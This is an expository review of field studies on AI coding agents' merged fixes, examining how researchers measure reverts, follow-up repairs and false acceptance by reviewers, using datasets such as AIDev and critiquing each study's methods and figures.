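# Accepted machine-generated fixes that are later reverted or found defective: the field evidence

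## What does it mean to accept a wrong fix, and what traces does it leave?

A machine-generated fix is a software change written by a program to repair a fault. The program can be a bot that applies one fixed rule, such as raising the version number of an outdated library, or a program-repair tool, which searches for an edit that makes a failing test pass. Increasingly, it is an AI coding agent, a language model that runs in a loop, reading and editing files and running tests until it signals that the task is done. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, estimated that 15 to 19% of projects on GitHub showed traces of such agents by October 2025.

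Developers sometimes approve wrong fixes from these programs, a mistake called overacceptance. It is hard to study in real projects because a project records every approval, but nobody keeps a list of which approved changes were wrong.

### The path of a fix

Most fixes begin with an issue, a written report of a problem. A person or an agent then writes a patch, a set of edits meant to correct the problem, and stores it in Git, the program that keeps the history of most open-source code. Git saves work as commits. Its glossary defines a commit as "a single point in the Git history", which means a saved state of the project with an author, a date and a message.

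The next step is the pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that a project can review and then merge or close. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists catching bugs before they reach the main branch as the first reason to use one. Opening a PR usually starts the project's automatic tests. These stop many bad patches, but they check only the behaviour someone wrote a test for, so a patch can pass all of them and still be wrong. A reviewer reads the change, comments, asks for revisions, and approves or rejects it. Merging adds the approved change to the project's main code.

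*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) shows one such path from a real project. GitHub Copilot, an AI agent, received an issue, wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent replied and addressed the comment in a new commit.

Two Git commands are useful for reading a project's history after a merge. According to Git's documentation, `git revert` records a new commit that undoes an earlier, often faulty one, and `git blame` shows which commit and author last modified each line of a file. Researchers usually start with `git blame` when they want to know where a faulty line came from.

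A wrong fix can show up later as a revert, a second fix to the same code, an early rewrite of the lines it added, or a new bug whose repair can be traced to those lines. It can also leave no trace, since a revert appears only if someone notices the fault, connects it to the fix and decides to undo the change. A later edit doesn't prove that the fix was wrong, because developers also edit sound code to add features or adapt it to a changed environment. For this reason, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which followed merged lines until someone modified them, treats a modification as neutral. Researchers can avoid relying on later events by rechecking merged fixes themselves, but this takes much more work per fix.

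### Four ways to be wrong

The most obvious failure is a fix that leaves the underlying problem in place. Maintainers, the people who run a project, often close pull requests for this reason, and *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) categorizes such changes as "incorrect fix". A fix can also solve only part of the problem, say for one kind of input and not for another, or solve the problem but break something else. And a fix can work as intended but still be unwanted, because the maintainers prefer another design, have already solved the problem elsewhere, or no longer care about it.

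*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) estimates how often the fixes that projects turned away were faulty and how often they were unwanted. It covers 8,106 PRs by AI agents that a classifier had labelled as fixes. Projects had merged 5,267 (65.0%), closed 2,113 without merging and left the rest open. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 326 PRs closed without merging and gave each a main reason for closure. The fix was incorrect or incomplete in 50 cases (15.3%) and failed existing tests or caused new failures in another 59 (18.1%). Unwanted fixes were at least as common. Another PR had already solved the problem in 72 cases, the issue had become obsolete or unimportant in 26, and maintainers declined the result after rounds of revision in 16. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers agent PRs of every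 kind, also reports duplicates and unwanted features among the reasons for rejection.

The unwanted fix is harder to measure than the other three kinds, for which someone could in principle write a test that exposes the fault. A project decides whether it wants a working change, and it may decide differently a month later. If it then reverts the change, the history contains the same sort of commit as it would for a broken fix, and a reader can tell which it was only from the commit message or the discussion around it.

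### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose agents submit 1,000 fixes to a project and 200 of them are wrong. Reviewers approve 50 of the wrong fixes and 750 of the right ones.

| | Approved | Turned down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixes | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Right fixes | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong submissions that reviewers approve, and the defect share is the share of approved submissions that are wrong. If reviewers receive 200 wrong submissions and approve 50 of them, the false-acceptance rate is 25%. If they approve 800 submissions in total, including those 50, the defect share is 6.25%. The false-acceptance rate measures how well reviewers catch bad work. The defect share describes the code the project accepts, which depends on both the reviewers and the quality of what they receive.

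Write $w$ for the share of submissions that are wrong, $F$ for the false-acceptance rate and $A$ for the share of right fixes that reviewers approve (here 750 of 800, or 93.75%). The defect share is then

$$D = \frac{wF}{wF + (1-w)A}.$$

With equally careful reviewers, the share of approved fixes that are defective still depends on how many of the proposed fixes are wrong. If 600 of the 1,000 fixes are wrong, the same reviewers approve 150 of those and 375 of the correct ones, and the defect share rises to 28.6%. If only 40 are wrong, they approve 10 of those and 900 of the correct ones, and the share falls to 1.1%.

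Projects with the same defect share can also have different false-acceptance rates. A second project that received 800 fixes, 50 of them wrong, and approved them all without looking would have a defect share of 6.25%, the same as in the table, but a false-acceptance rate of 100%. Its merged code could be identical to the first project's, line for line. Nothing that later happens to the merged code can distinguish the two projects, because they differ only in the fixes that the first one rejected.

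### Why the laboratory can measure what the field cannot

In an experiment, researchers know which patches are wrong before anyone reviews them, so they can measure the false-acceptance rate directly. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real GitHub issues, but 55 were wrong, most of them identified by a stricter set of tests. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, and accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong ones, depending on the model and effort level.

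The same experiment shows that the defect share among accepted patches depends heavily on how many of the reviewed patches are wrong. Over all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted a wrong patch in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected a correct one in 27 of 315. Half of the patches they accepted were therefore wrong (290 of 578), but that share is high because most of the reviews (495 of 810) were of wrong patches. Shen and colleagues found that about one in six of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's ordinary tests is wrong. At that proportion, the same pooled rates would give a defect share of about 11%.

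Even in an experiment, where patches are labelled correct or wrong, the labels are less certain than they look. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels against written rules, they changed 11. They relabelled three patches from correct to wrong and eight from wrong to correct, seven of those eight because the failing test required a detail, such as a particular helper name, that the issue never mentions. For 32 of the final 55 wrong patches, the issue may still not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

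The calculation needs the number of wrong fixes that were merged and the number that were rejected, and a field researcher has neither. Merged fixes include both right and wrong ones, and only some of the wrong ones are discovered. A rejected PR was not necessarily wrong, and the reason for closing it is often missing. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, maintainers had closed a majority of the PRs without any comment or review.

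Alam and colleagues count 5,267 merged fixes and 2,113 closed ones. If their sample is typical, projects rejected about 324 of the closed fixes for being incorrect or incomplete. If 1% of the merged fixes were also wrong, projects would have accepted 53 of 377 wrong fixes, a false-acceptance rate of about 14%. If 10% were wrong, the rate would be about 62%. The rate therefore depends almost entirely on the defect share of merged fixes, which nobody recorded. The 324 is also uncertain, because the study assigned each PR only one main reason, so a wrong fix closed for inactivity is counted only under inactivity.

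Some wrong fixes are never recorded. Robbes and colleagues point out that OpenAI's agent Codex tends to revise its work with the developer in private before a PR exists, whereas Copilot opens a draft PR and revises it in public. In October 2025, projects had merged 86.6% of Codex's PRs and 63.2% of Copilot's. Excluding drafts raised Copilot's figure to 93.1%. A bad attempt that a developer discards in private is missing from every count of wrong submissions, so the two agents' records begin at different stages of the work.

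### The AIDev dataset

Much of the field evidence on agents comes from one dataset, AIDev. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) released it in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* with 456,535 agent PRs. Their 2026 version has 932,791, from five agents and 116,211 repositories (a repository is a project's code and its history). For a curated subset of 33,596 PRs, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), the dataset also includes review comments, linked issues and the changes in each commit. A language model labelled each PR in this subset by purpose, and about a quarter are fixes.

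An agent PR is a PR attributed to an AI coding agent by the traces the agent leaves. Li and colleagues found these PRs with one GitHub search per agent, and the table lists each search next to that agent's numbers. The counts for the whole collection come from Rahman and colleagues, those for the curated subset from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), and those for fixes from Alam and colleagues.

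| Agent | Trace that marks the PR | All PRs | Curated subset | Fixes in the subset | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name begins with codex/ | 814,522 | 21,799 | 4,338 | 3,539 (81.6%) |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name begins with copilot/, and Copilot's account opened it | 50,447 | 4,970 | 1,993 | 845 (42.4%) |
| Cursor | Branch name begins with cursor/ | 32,941 | 1,541 | 411 | 281 (68.4%) |
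| Devin | Devin's bot account opened it | 29,744 | 4,827 | 1,249 | 536 (42.9%) |
| Claude Code | Text contains "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 5,137 | 459 | 115 | 66 (57.4%) |

Codex accounts for 87% of the whole collection and two thirds of the merged fixes in the subset. An average over "agent PRs" therefore mostly reflects Codex, unless a study weights the agents or analyzes them separately. Most studies also count all merged agent PRs, including features and documentation, so their figures may not hold for fixes.

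These traces miss a lot of agent work. Developers can switch off an agent's signature, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that forbid the agent to sign its commits under any circumstances. More than 40% of the projects with signs of agent use had none in their commits. Claude Code, the agent with the highest adoption in their data, did not open PRs as part of its normal workflow until late September 2025, which helps explain its tiny share of AIDev. The PRs that researchers use as the human comparison may also include unmarked agent work.

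The opposite error is a PR that carries an agent's mark but contains a person's code. This can happen because, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and most Cursor PRs are submitted under the developer's own account, and a developer can add commits to any of them. Rahman and colleagues inspected the commits that changed source files in a random sample of 325 merged agent PRs. The agent made all the substantive changes in 218 PRs (67.1%) and shared them with a person in another 71 (21.8%), so it contributed substantive changes to 88.9% of the sample. Another 20 PRs (6.2%) were entirely human work, and 16 were unclear. A second rater independently labelled 100 of the PRs and agreed closely with the first (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

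So the label is reasonably accurate, though more so for some agents than others. Among the audited PRs included in the study's main analysis, Devin had made substantive changes in 98.4% of those attributed to it, compared with 82.8% for the other four agents combined. PRs that mix agent and human work matter most for questions about mistakes, because a person may have introduced the fault.

AIDev's age is a bigger limitation than its labels. The dataset ends on 1 August 2025, and its Codex PRs start on 16 May 2025, so they cover the product's first eleven weeks. Researchers can keep tracking the merged code, but agents from that period wrote it. Robbes and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a model can complete on its own doubles every seven months. At that pace, agents in December 2026 would manage tasks nearly five times as long as in August 2025. Most published figures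 on what happens to agent code after merge therefore describe much weaker agents than developers now use.

It is unclear which way this biases the results. Stronger agents presumably submit fewer wrong fixes, which lowers the defect share even if reviewers work exactly as before. But the false-acceptance rate could well rise at the same time, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

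## How often are merged machine-written changes reverted?

A revert is the plainest sign that developers regret a merge. Published revert rates for GitHub Copilot's pull requests (PRs) differ about twentyfold. *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) found a reverting commit in 7.6% of Copilot's PRs, while *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) put Copilot's revert rate at 12.5%. Microsoft's .NET runtime team counted 3 reverts among 535 merged Copilot PRs, or 0.6%.

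All three figures cover every kind of PR, including both fixes and features. They seem to differ mostly because the studies defined reverts differently.

### How researchers detect reverts

Reverts are easiest to trace when a developer uses `git revert` or GitHub's Revert button, because a program can then identify exactly which change was undone. `git revert` proposes a commit message that begins with the word "Revert" and the earlier commit's title, followed by that commit's hash, the string of letters and digits that identifies it. The Revert button undoes a whole merged PR by opening a new one, whose title repeats the old title and whose branch name contains the old PR's number.

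Developers can edit that message, though, or undo a change by hand, and then the reference is often missing. Researchers can search for words such as "revert", "roll back" and "back out", which finds more reverts but also more false matches, such as a commit titled "Add a button to revert edits" that adds a feature. Even when a commit is a real revert, such as "Revert the timeout change", a researcher still has to work out which of several timeout changes it undid.

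Another method is to look for restored content instead of relying on commit messages. Git gives every version of a file a hash computed from its contents. If a file has the same hash before a PR and at some point after it, but a different one in between, somebody has undone the PR's change to that file, whatever they wrote in the message. But a single unrelated edit elsewhere in the file also changes the hash, so researchers have to compare frequently edited files line by line. Hashes also match when developers deliberately switch a setting back and forth.

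All of these methods miss fixes that are only partly undone. For example, an agent might fix dropped connections by adding a time limit and a retry loop, and the loop might then overload the server. If a maintainer deletes the loop in a commit called "Simplify client" but keeps the time limit, the message contains no keyword and the file never returns to its earlier state, so the methods count the fix as a success. The same happens when someone replaces a faulty function with a new one. Kraishan acknowledges that searching commit messages misses such silent rewrites. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), a study of Linux kernel patches, counts only explicit reverts, on the grounds that any rule for detecting the others would introduce errors.

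Library version updates are especially easy to undo without a recognizable revert, because a developer can change the number back and write a commit message like "Pin parser to 2.3".

The way a project merges PRs also affects which reverts a study can find. A squash merge combines all of a PR's commits into one, and a later revert names that combined commit. Other projects keep the individual commits and add a merge commit on top. A developer can then undo the whole PR by reverting the merge commit, with a message that doesn't mention the individual commits. A study that searches revert messages for each individual commit's hash will miss that revert.

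### Reverts inside a pull request

Oukay and colleagues examined 33,580 agent PRs with 86,315 commits and found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of the PRs, or about 890. The rate ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. They say the reverted work was judged unsuitable "after integration", which seems to mean after merge.

The PR and commit counts suggest that the reverting commits are probably part of the agent PRs themselves, which would mean that an agent or a developer undid earlier work while the PR was still open. The curated subset of AIDev, which includes unmerged PRs, has only 16 more PRs than Oukay and colleagues' dataset. Li and colleagues link 88,576 commits to the subset's PRs, which is within 3% of Oukay and colleagues' total.

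A PR can contain a reverting commit even if nobody accepted a wrong change. For example, Copilot might open a PR to fix a date bug and, in its third commit, also rewrite the logging code. If the reviewer objects, Copilot can revert that commit before the reviewer approves the rest. If the project then squashes the PR, neither the rewrite nor its removal appears in the main history.

So a high rate on this measure can come from strict review as well as from bad code. Oukay and colleagues take the differences between agents as a sign that some generate less reliable code. But part of the difference probably reflects where each agent revises its work, since every false start in one of Copilot's public drafts can become a commit in the PR. Reviewers also scrutinize Copilot's PRs most closely. Among Copilot PRs with review records, Kraishan counted an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests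 for changes per PR.

Codex also lowers the overall rate because it dominates the curated subset. The combined rate for the other four agents is roughly 6%.

A PR can also contain a reverting commit because it was opened only to undo an earlier change, perhaps one that a person wrote. Such a PR counts as agent activity, but it isn't evidence that the agent's own code was defective.

### Reverts of anything in the same file

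For each merged PR, Kraishan retrieved from GitHub every commit in the 90 days after the merge that touched the file the PR had changed most, and flagged those whose messages looked like reverts. By this measure, the revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 10.5% for Claude Code, 11.4% for Cursor, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin, compared with 11.5% for human PRs. The difference from the human rate was statistically significant only for Codex (odds ratio 0.50) and Devin (1.31).

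Kraishan does not describe checking whether the flagged commit undid the PR in question. A revert of any other change to the same file would apparently count too, and busy files have many other changes.

Suppose ten agent PRs, merged in the same week, each correctly fix a different fault in `settings.py`, a file that most of the project depends on. Eight weeks later, a developer merges an unrelated change to that file, finds that the program no longer starts, and reverts the change the next day. Because this revert touches the same file within 90 days of all ten merges, the measure counts all ten PRs as reverted. It would have counted none if each fix had been in a separate file with no later reverts.

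More generally, suppose that a file receives $k$ later commits within the window and that each has a probability $r$ of being a revert of something unrelated. If these events are independent, the chance of flagging a perfectly good PR is

$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

With $r$ at 1%, a file with 3 later commits has a false rate of 3%, one with 12 has a rate of 11.4%, and one with 70 has a rate of about 50%. Twelve commits in 90 days would not be unusual for a central file, and they are enough to produce about the rate Kraishan reports for humans.

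But file traffic can't explain the whole pattern. The files that Codex changed later received slightly more commits than those in human PRs, yet Codex's revert rate was half the rate for human PRs. The choice of human baseline is likely another factor.

Kraishan's 4,027 human PRs come from 810 repositories that also contain agent PRs. Those repositories hold only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent PRs, but the revert comparison also includes agent PRs from other repositories. The Codex group alone has 17,756 merged PRs, so at least 8,006 of them (45%) must come from repositories that contributed no human PRs. Kraishan also capped the number of human PRs per repository so that no single project would dominate, but describes no such cap for agent PRs.

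This could produce a large difference by itself. Suppose the measure flags 12% of PRs in one group of projects, whoever wrote them, and 2% in another group, perhaps because developers there rarely write "revert" in their messages. If all the human PRs come from the first group and the Codex PRs come equally from both, the measure flags 7% of Codex PRs and 12% of human PRs, even if they are equally good.

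Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that Kraishan's tests pool the PRs without accounting for which repository each came from. Such tests treat every PR as independent evidence, so a single revert would count ten times in the `settings.py` example. The confidence interval for Codex's odds ratio, 0.44 to 0.57, is therefore probably too narrow.

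Gupta (2026), whose company Greptile sells AI code review, matched reverts to PRs by GitHub's branch names in *Rise of the Overnight Agents*. There were 1.19 reverts per 1,000 merged PRs for Codex, 2.72 for humans and 3.50 for Devin. Agent-written and other PRs by the same developers had broadly similar revert rates. The three groups are in the same order as in Kraishan's data, so that ranking may still be right, but Gupta's rates are forty to fifty times lower. A shorter follow-up and a different set of projects may explain some of the gap, though its size suggests that most of the reverts Kraishan flagged undid something other than the PR.

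### Rates of around one percent

Between May 2025 and March 2026, the .NET team found 3 reverts among 535 merged Copilot PRs (0.6%) and 33 among 4,251 other merged PRs (0.8%). The team considers the difference too small to be meaningful. With only three reverts, Copilot's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.6%. The team searched for merged PRs that had "revert" in the title and referred to another PR by number or title, and it notes that it may have missed reverts done by other means.

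The comparison group combines human PRs with 666 from bots, including Dependabot, which proposes updates to outdated libraries. The team doesn't report how many of the 33 reverts undid bot PRs, so its data don't provide a separate revert rate for dependency updates. If none did, the revert rate for human PRs was 0.9%.

Several things favoured Copilot in this count. Maintainers chose its tasks and tended to give it more bounded ones than they took on themselves. About 66% of the lines its merged PRs added were test code, compared with 50% in a sample of human PRs, and a poor test rarely does enough damage to force a revert. Many of the PRs had also had little time to be reverted, because Copilot had opened 518 of its 878 PRs since the start of 2026, less than twelve weeks before the team gathered the data. Maintainers had closed 32% of the decided Copilot PRs without merging them, compared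 with 13% for Microsoft's own developers, so the low revert rate is a result of their review as well as the agent's work.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) studied commits instead of PRs. It searched World of Code, an archive covering more than 180 million repositories, for traces of agents, such as agent accounts and signatures in commit messages. The search found agents that AIDev mostly misses, such as Claude Code, with 850,157 commits. The paper's revert rates also cover OpenHands, an open-source agent, and Aider, an assistant that marks its work by adding its name to the developer's.

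In the same projects, 55.4% of Claude Code commits had bug-fix keywords in their messages, compared with 41.8% of human commits. Fixes are therefore common in this sample, but the revert rates cover all commits. Developers who use these tools often commit directly, so some of the code may never have gone through a PR. Reverting that code corrects the developer's own judgement, not a separate reviewer's mistake.

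Of the studies here, only the Linux study reports figures for bug fixes alone. It compares patches that developers wrote by hand, patches that they wrote after a bug-detection tool flagged the fault, and patches that a program generated from a fix pattern. The patches in the last group are strictly machine-generated, though by a much older and simpler technology than a language model.

| Source | What it counts | Machine-written changes reverted | Comparison changes reverted |
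|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Merged PRs of all kinds | Copilot: 0.6% | All other PRs, including bots: 0.8% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits of all kinds | Claude Code: 1.1% | Human: 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits of all kinds | Aider: 0.17% | Human: 0.90% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits of all kinds | OpenHands: 1.38% | Human: 1.03% |
| *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* | Linux bug fixes | Generated from patterns: 0.32% | Written by hand: 2.81%; by hand after a tool's warning: 0.27% |

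Machine-written changes have the lower revert rate in most of these comparisons, but the tasks differ. In Linux, hand-written fixes had a revert rate of 2.81% in general but only 0.27% when a tool had found the fault. Faults that a tool can recognize are probably simpler to repair. The rate for generated patches was 0.32%, close to that of hand-written fixes for tool-found faults, so it may have little to do with who or what wrote them.

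Khosravani and Mockus suggest a similar explanation for OpenHands, the one agent with a higher rate than humans. Developers use it heavily in new projects, where experimental commits are more common.

Measured revert rates also depend on how long changes are tracked. In the Linux data, the median delay before a revert was 20 days for the generated patches and 250 days for the hand-written patches that followed a tool's warning. A 90-day window like Kraishan's would miss more than half of the reverts of those hand-written patches. It would also make a group with slow reverts look better than one with fast reverts, even if developers eventually reverted the same share of each.

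Short follow-up may also make the agents' revert rates look too low in the commit data. Claude Code's commits begin in March 2025 and the archive's snapshot dates from that autumn, so none of them had much more than eight months to be reverted. Unless the human commits come from the same months, developers have had longer to find fault with them.

### Why developers revert

Oukay and colleagues also read 500 reverting commits and sorted the reasons into eight categories. The most common category was unintended side effects and overengineering (22.33%), followed by functional incorrectness (22.13%), code quality (17.71%) and dependency management (12.47%). The other four categories made up the remaining quarter.

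Only functional incorrectness clearly means that the code did the wrong thing. Side effects and overengineering share a category, but a side effect can be a serious fault, while an overengineered change may work perfectly and just be more than the maintainers wanted. Dependency problems are also mixed, since a new library can break the build or merely be unwelcome. About 22% of the reverts corrected an error if only functional incorrectness is counted, and 57% did if every side effect, overengineered change and dependency problem is included. Treating every revert as a wrong change could therefore overstate the number of errors by a factor of two to four.

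Oukay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with scope and context, and less with purely functional defects. The ranking only weakly supports this. The top two categories differ by 0.2 percentage points, or one commit in a sample of 500, and counting side effects and overengineering separately would probably put functional incorrectness first.

These proportions may not apply to reverts after merge. Undoing a commit in an open PR takes almost no effort, so a developer can do it over a matter of taste. After merge, other people may already depend on the code. In the Linux kernel, where patches pass through a hierarchy of maintainers before reaching the main version, the researchers expected a revert to have a strong justification. Functional faults could well make up a larger share of reverts there, and of post-merge reverts generally, than in Oukay and colleagues' sample.

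What happens after a revert can help show whether the change was reverted because of an error. If the project merges it again unaltered a week later, the problem was probably timing, such as an imminent release or a clash with someone else's work. If the change comes back with a correction, the first version was faulty or incomplete. If it never comes back, it may have been broken or merely unwanted.

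Wrong fixes also differ in how likely they are to be reverted. A developer can easily undo a recent change that nothing else relies on. Once later commits build on the faulty code, removing it would break them too, so the practical choice is to repair it with another fix.

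## How often does a merged change need a follow-up fix?

A follow-up fix is harder to find in a project's history than a revert. Git's revert command names the commit it undoes, but an ordinary fix often doesn't mention the change it repairs, so researchers have to work out the connection themselves.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) made the most careful attempt so far to measure how often merged changes need follow-up fixes. They started with 6,774 merged agent PRs from the AIDev projects with more than 500 stars and looked for later PRs that repaired them. The merged PRs include features and documentation as well as fixes, and they give no separate rate for fixes.

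### From candidate fixes to verified ones

For each merged PR, the researchers first collected candidates, meaning later PRs that met four conditions:

- The later PR merged in the same repository within 30 days.
- AIDev's automatic label described it as a fix.
- It changed at least one file that the earlier PR had also changed.
- At least one shared file was not boilerplate, such as a changelog or a generated list of library versions, because almost every PR touches those.

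Of the 4,505 PRs merged at least 30 days before the data ended, 1,032 (22.9%) had at least one candidate follow-up fix.

Like the reverts that Kraishan counted, a candidate may be unrelated to the earlier change. For example, a PR that corrects an old misspelled heading in the same file would meet all four conditions, even if the agent's change was fine.

Two of the researchers therefore read 50 pairs of PRs and decided whether the later one was a "direct fix", meaning that it repaired a defect, a regression, or wrong or incomplete behaviour that the earlier PR had introduced or left behind. They agreed on 45 of the 50 pairs (a kappa of 0.77) and used those 45 to develop instructions for an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge then labelled the other 2,510 agent pairs and 2,206 pairs in which a human had written the earlier PR. One researcher checked a new sample of the judge's labels and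 agreed with 54 of 60 "direct fix" labels, a precision of 90% that was the same for agent and human merges.

After this step, only 203 of the 4,505 agent merges (4.5%) had a verified follow-up fix. The judge got 10% of direct fixes wrong, and allowing for this lowers the rate to 4.1%.

| Agent | Merged PRs | With a candidate fix | With a verified fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,049 | 24.8% | 5.5% |
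| Devin | 1,519 | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 721 | 23.4% | 3.5% |
| Cursor | 153 | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 63 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| All | 4,505 | 22.9% | 4.5% |

Verification also changes how the agents rank. Copilot has the second-highest rate of candidate fixes but the second-lowest rate of verified ones, while Cursor moves from fourth place to second. But Cursor's rate is based on only eight merges, and Claude Code's on two.

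The correction to 4.1% accounts only for the judge's false alarms, but the judge may also have missed real fixes. The two researchers agreed on a direct fix in at least 14 of their 50 pairs (28%), while the judge accepted only about 10% of the remaining agent pairs. Unless the researchers picked their 50 pairs to include extra fixes, the judge was considerably stricter than they were, and the true rate, even among these candidates, is well above 4.5%.

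### What looser counts measure

Of the merges with a candidate follow-up fix, four in five had none that was verified. A study that counted any later fix to the same file would therefore have reported about five times the verified rate.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, show how a loose count can also produce a false difference between AI and human code. They studied a software company that labels its AI-authored PRs. They had no data on which files each PR changed, so they checked whether the same author opened any bug-fix PR in the same repository within seven days of a merge. This happened after 45.5% of merges. After controlling for author, month and change size, they found it was 5.3 percentage points more common for AI-authored PRs.

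He and colleagues found that new-feature PRs were also 4.8 points more common after AI-authored PRs, though a defect in the earlier PR shouldn't cause new-feature work. Developers were more active overall after merging AI-authored PRs, but the share of that activity spent on fixes wasn't noticeably larger (p = 0.78), so the increase in fixes doesn't necessarily mean the code was worse.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified follow-up fixes by words such as "fix" and "revert" in later commit messages. They found that code developers had marked in comments as AI-generated was slightly more likely to get a follow-up fix within 90 days. They didn't check what those commits repaired. The AI-involved code also received more later changes in general, so the difference may be the same effect that He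 and colleagues found.

The share of later commits that are fixes is another loose measure of how often code needs repair, because it also falls when developers do more of other kinds of work. For example, ten fixes are 16.7% of 60 commits but only 11.8% of 85. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports a share of 11.73% for AI-generated files and 16.76% for human-written files. But the AI-generated files also received a larger share of feature commits (21.78%, compared with 15.10%), so their lower share of fixes doesn't show that they needed fewer repairs.

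### Comparing agents with humans

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also searched for fixes to human PRs from the same popular projects. The human data end on 28 June 2025, so they cut off the agent data on the same day for this comparison. Of 2,012 merged agent PRs, 74 (3.68%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 merged human PRs (2.34%), a difference of about 13 per 1,000.

Some of this difference could come from which projects agents work on. For example, 10% of merges might need a fix in project A and 2% in project B, regardless of who wrote them. If agents have 900 merges in A and 100 in B, and humans have 100 in A and 900 in B, then 9.2% of agent merges need a fix overall, compared with 2.8% of human merges, even though agents and humans have the same rate within each project.

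The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this problem by comparing agents with humans inside each repository and then combining the results. In repository $i$, let $a_i$ be the number of agent merges that needed a fix and $b_i$ the number that didn't. Let $c_i$ and $d_i$ be the same two numbers for human merges, and $n_i$ the total. The combined odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i / n_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i / n_i}.$$

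In the example, project A adds 8.1 to both the top and bottom sums, and project B adds 1.764 to both. The odds ratio is therefore exactly 1, meaning no difference. A repository with only agent merges or only human merges adds zero to both sums, so it doesn't affect the result.

In the real data, 218 repositories had both agent and human merges, and the odds ratio for needing a follow-up fix was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes are rare, this means an agent merge was roughly 1.6 times as likely to need one as a human merge in the same project. Pooling all the merges gives an odds ratio of 1.59, so the mix of projects explains little of the difference. The method doesn't adjust for differences within a project, such as developers giving agents different kinds of tasks from the ones they do themselves.

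The comparison also covers a narrower set of merges than the overall rate. Each merge needed 30 days of later data, so the latest ones date from the end of May 2025, about two weeks after Codex launched. Only four Cursor merges qualified, and none of Copilot's had a verified fix. Almost all of the 74 agent merges that needed a fix therefore came from Devin or from Codex's first two weeks.

A more serious problem is that the study had much better data on fixes by agents than on fixes by humans. It searched for fixes only among the PRs in its own dataset. AIDev was designed to include every PR that carries an agent's mark, but its human PRs are a sample. Li and colleagues drew 6,628 of them from 818 repositories, or about eight per repository for half a year of work. Large projects merge far more. The .NET runtime team, for example, merged more than 4,000 PRs besides Copilot's in ten months.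 The study couldn't find repairs that developers made in PRs outside the sample.

The sample probably misses more fixes to human merges than to agent merges, because it leaves out some human-made fixes, and humans opened 89.1% of the verified fixes to human merges but 27.4% of those to agent merges. If the sample contained half of all human-made fixes, adding the rest would raise the rate for human merges from 2.34% to about 4.4% and the rate for agent merges from 3.68% to about 4.7%, nearly closing the gap. If it contained only a third, human merges would have the higher rate.

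The odds ratio of 1.62 is weak evidence that agent merges need more repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that the comparison holds because they applied the same rules to both groups, but the same rules can give a biased result when one group's fixes are more often missing from the data.

### Who makes the repair, and how soon

About half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, for both agent and human merges. The agent that wrote the original PR opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agent merges, and a different agent opened 3.0%. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own merges, Devin 73% and Codex 59%.

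Agents also wrote most of the code in these repairs. Excluding Codex, which rarely signs its commits, 76.4% of the fix PRs that agents opened contained only agent commits. The PRs don't show who found the bugs, though, because a PR would look the same if a developer had found the bug and asked the agent to fix it.

The missing human PRs also affect these shares. If the sample contained only half of the human-made fixes, the true share of self-fixes would be about 55%.

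*Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) counts explicit references to earlier PRs and reports a very different result. When a PR or commit mentions an earlier PR, GitHub records this on the earlier PR's timeline. Of 33,596 agent PRs, including some that were never merged, 1,412 (4.2%) had at least one such reference. There were 2,010 references in total, 1,922 from humans and 88 from agents. In 84 of the 88, the agent was referring to its own earlier work.

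The researchers then read all 88 agent references and a sample of 125 human ones to find out why the later change mentioned the earlier PR.

| Reason for the reference | From agents | From humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the earlier PR | 46% | 30% |
| Revert it | 11% | 9% |
| Retire part of it | 11% | 2% |
| All corrective reasons | 68% | 41% |

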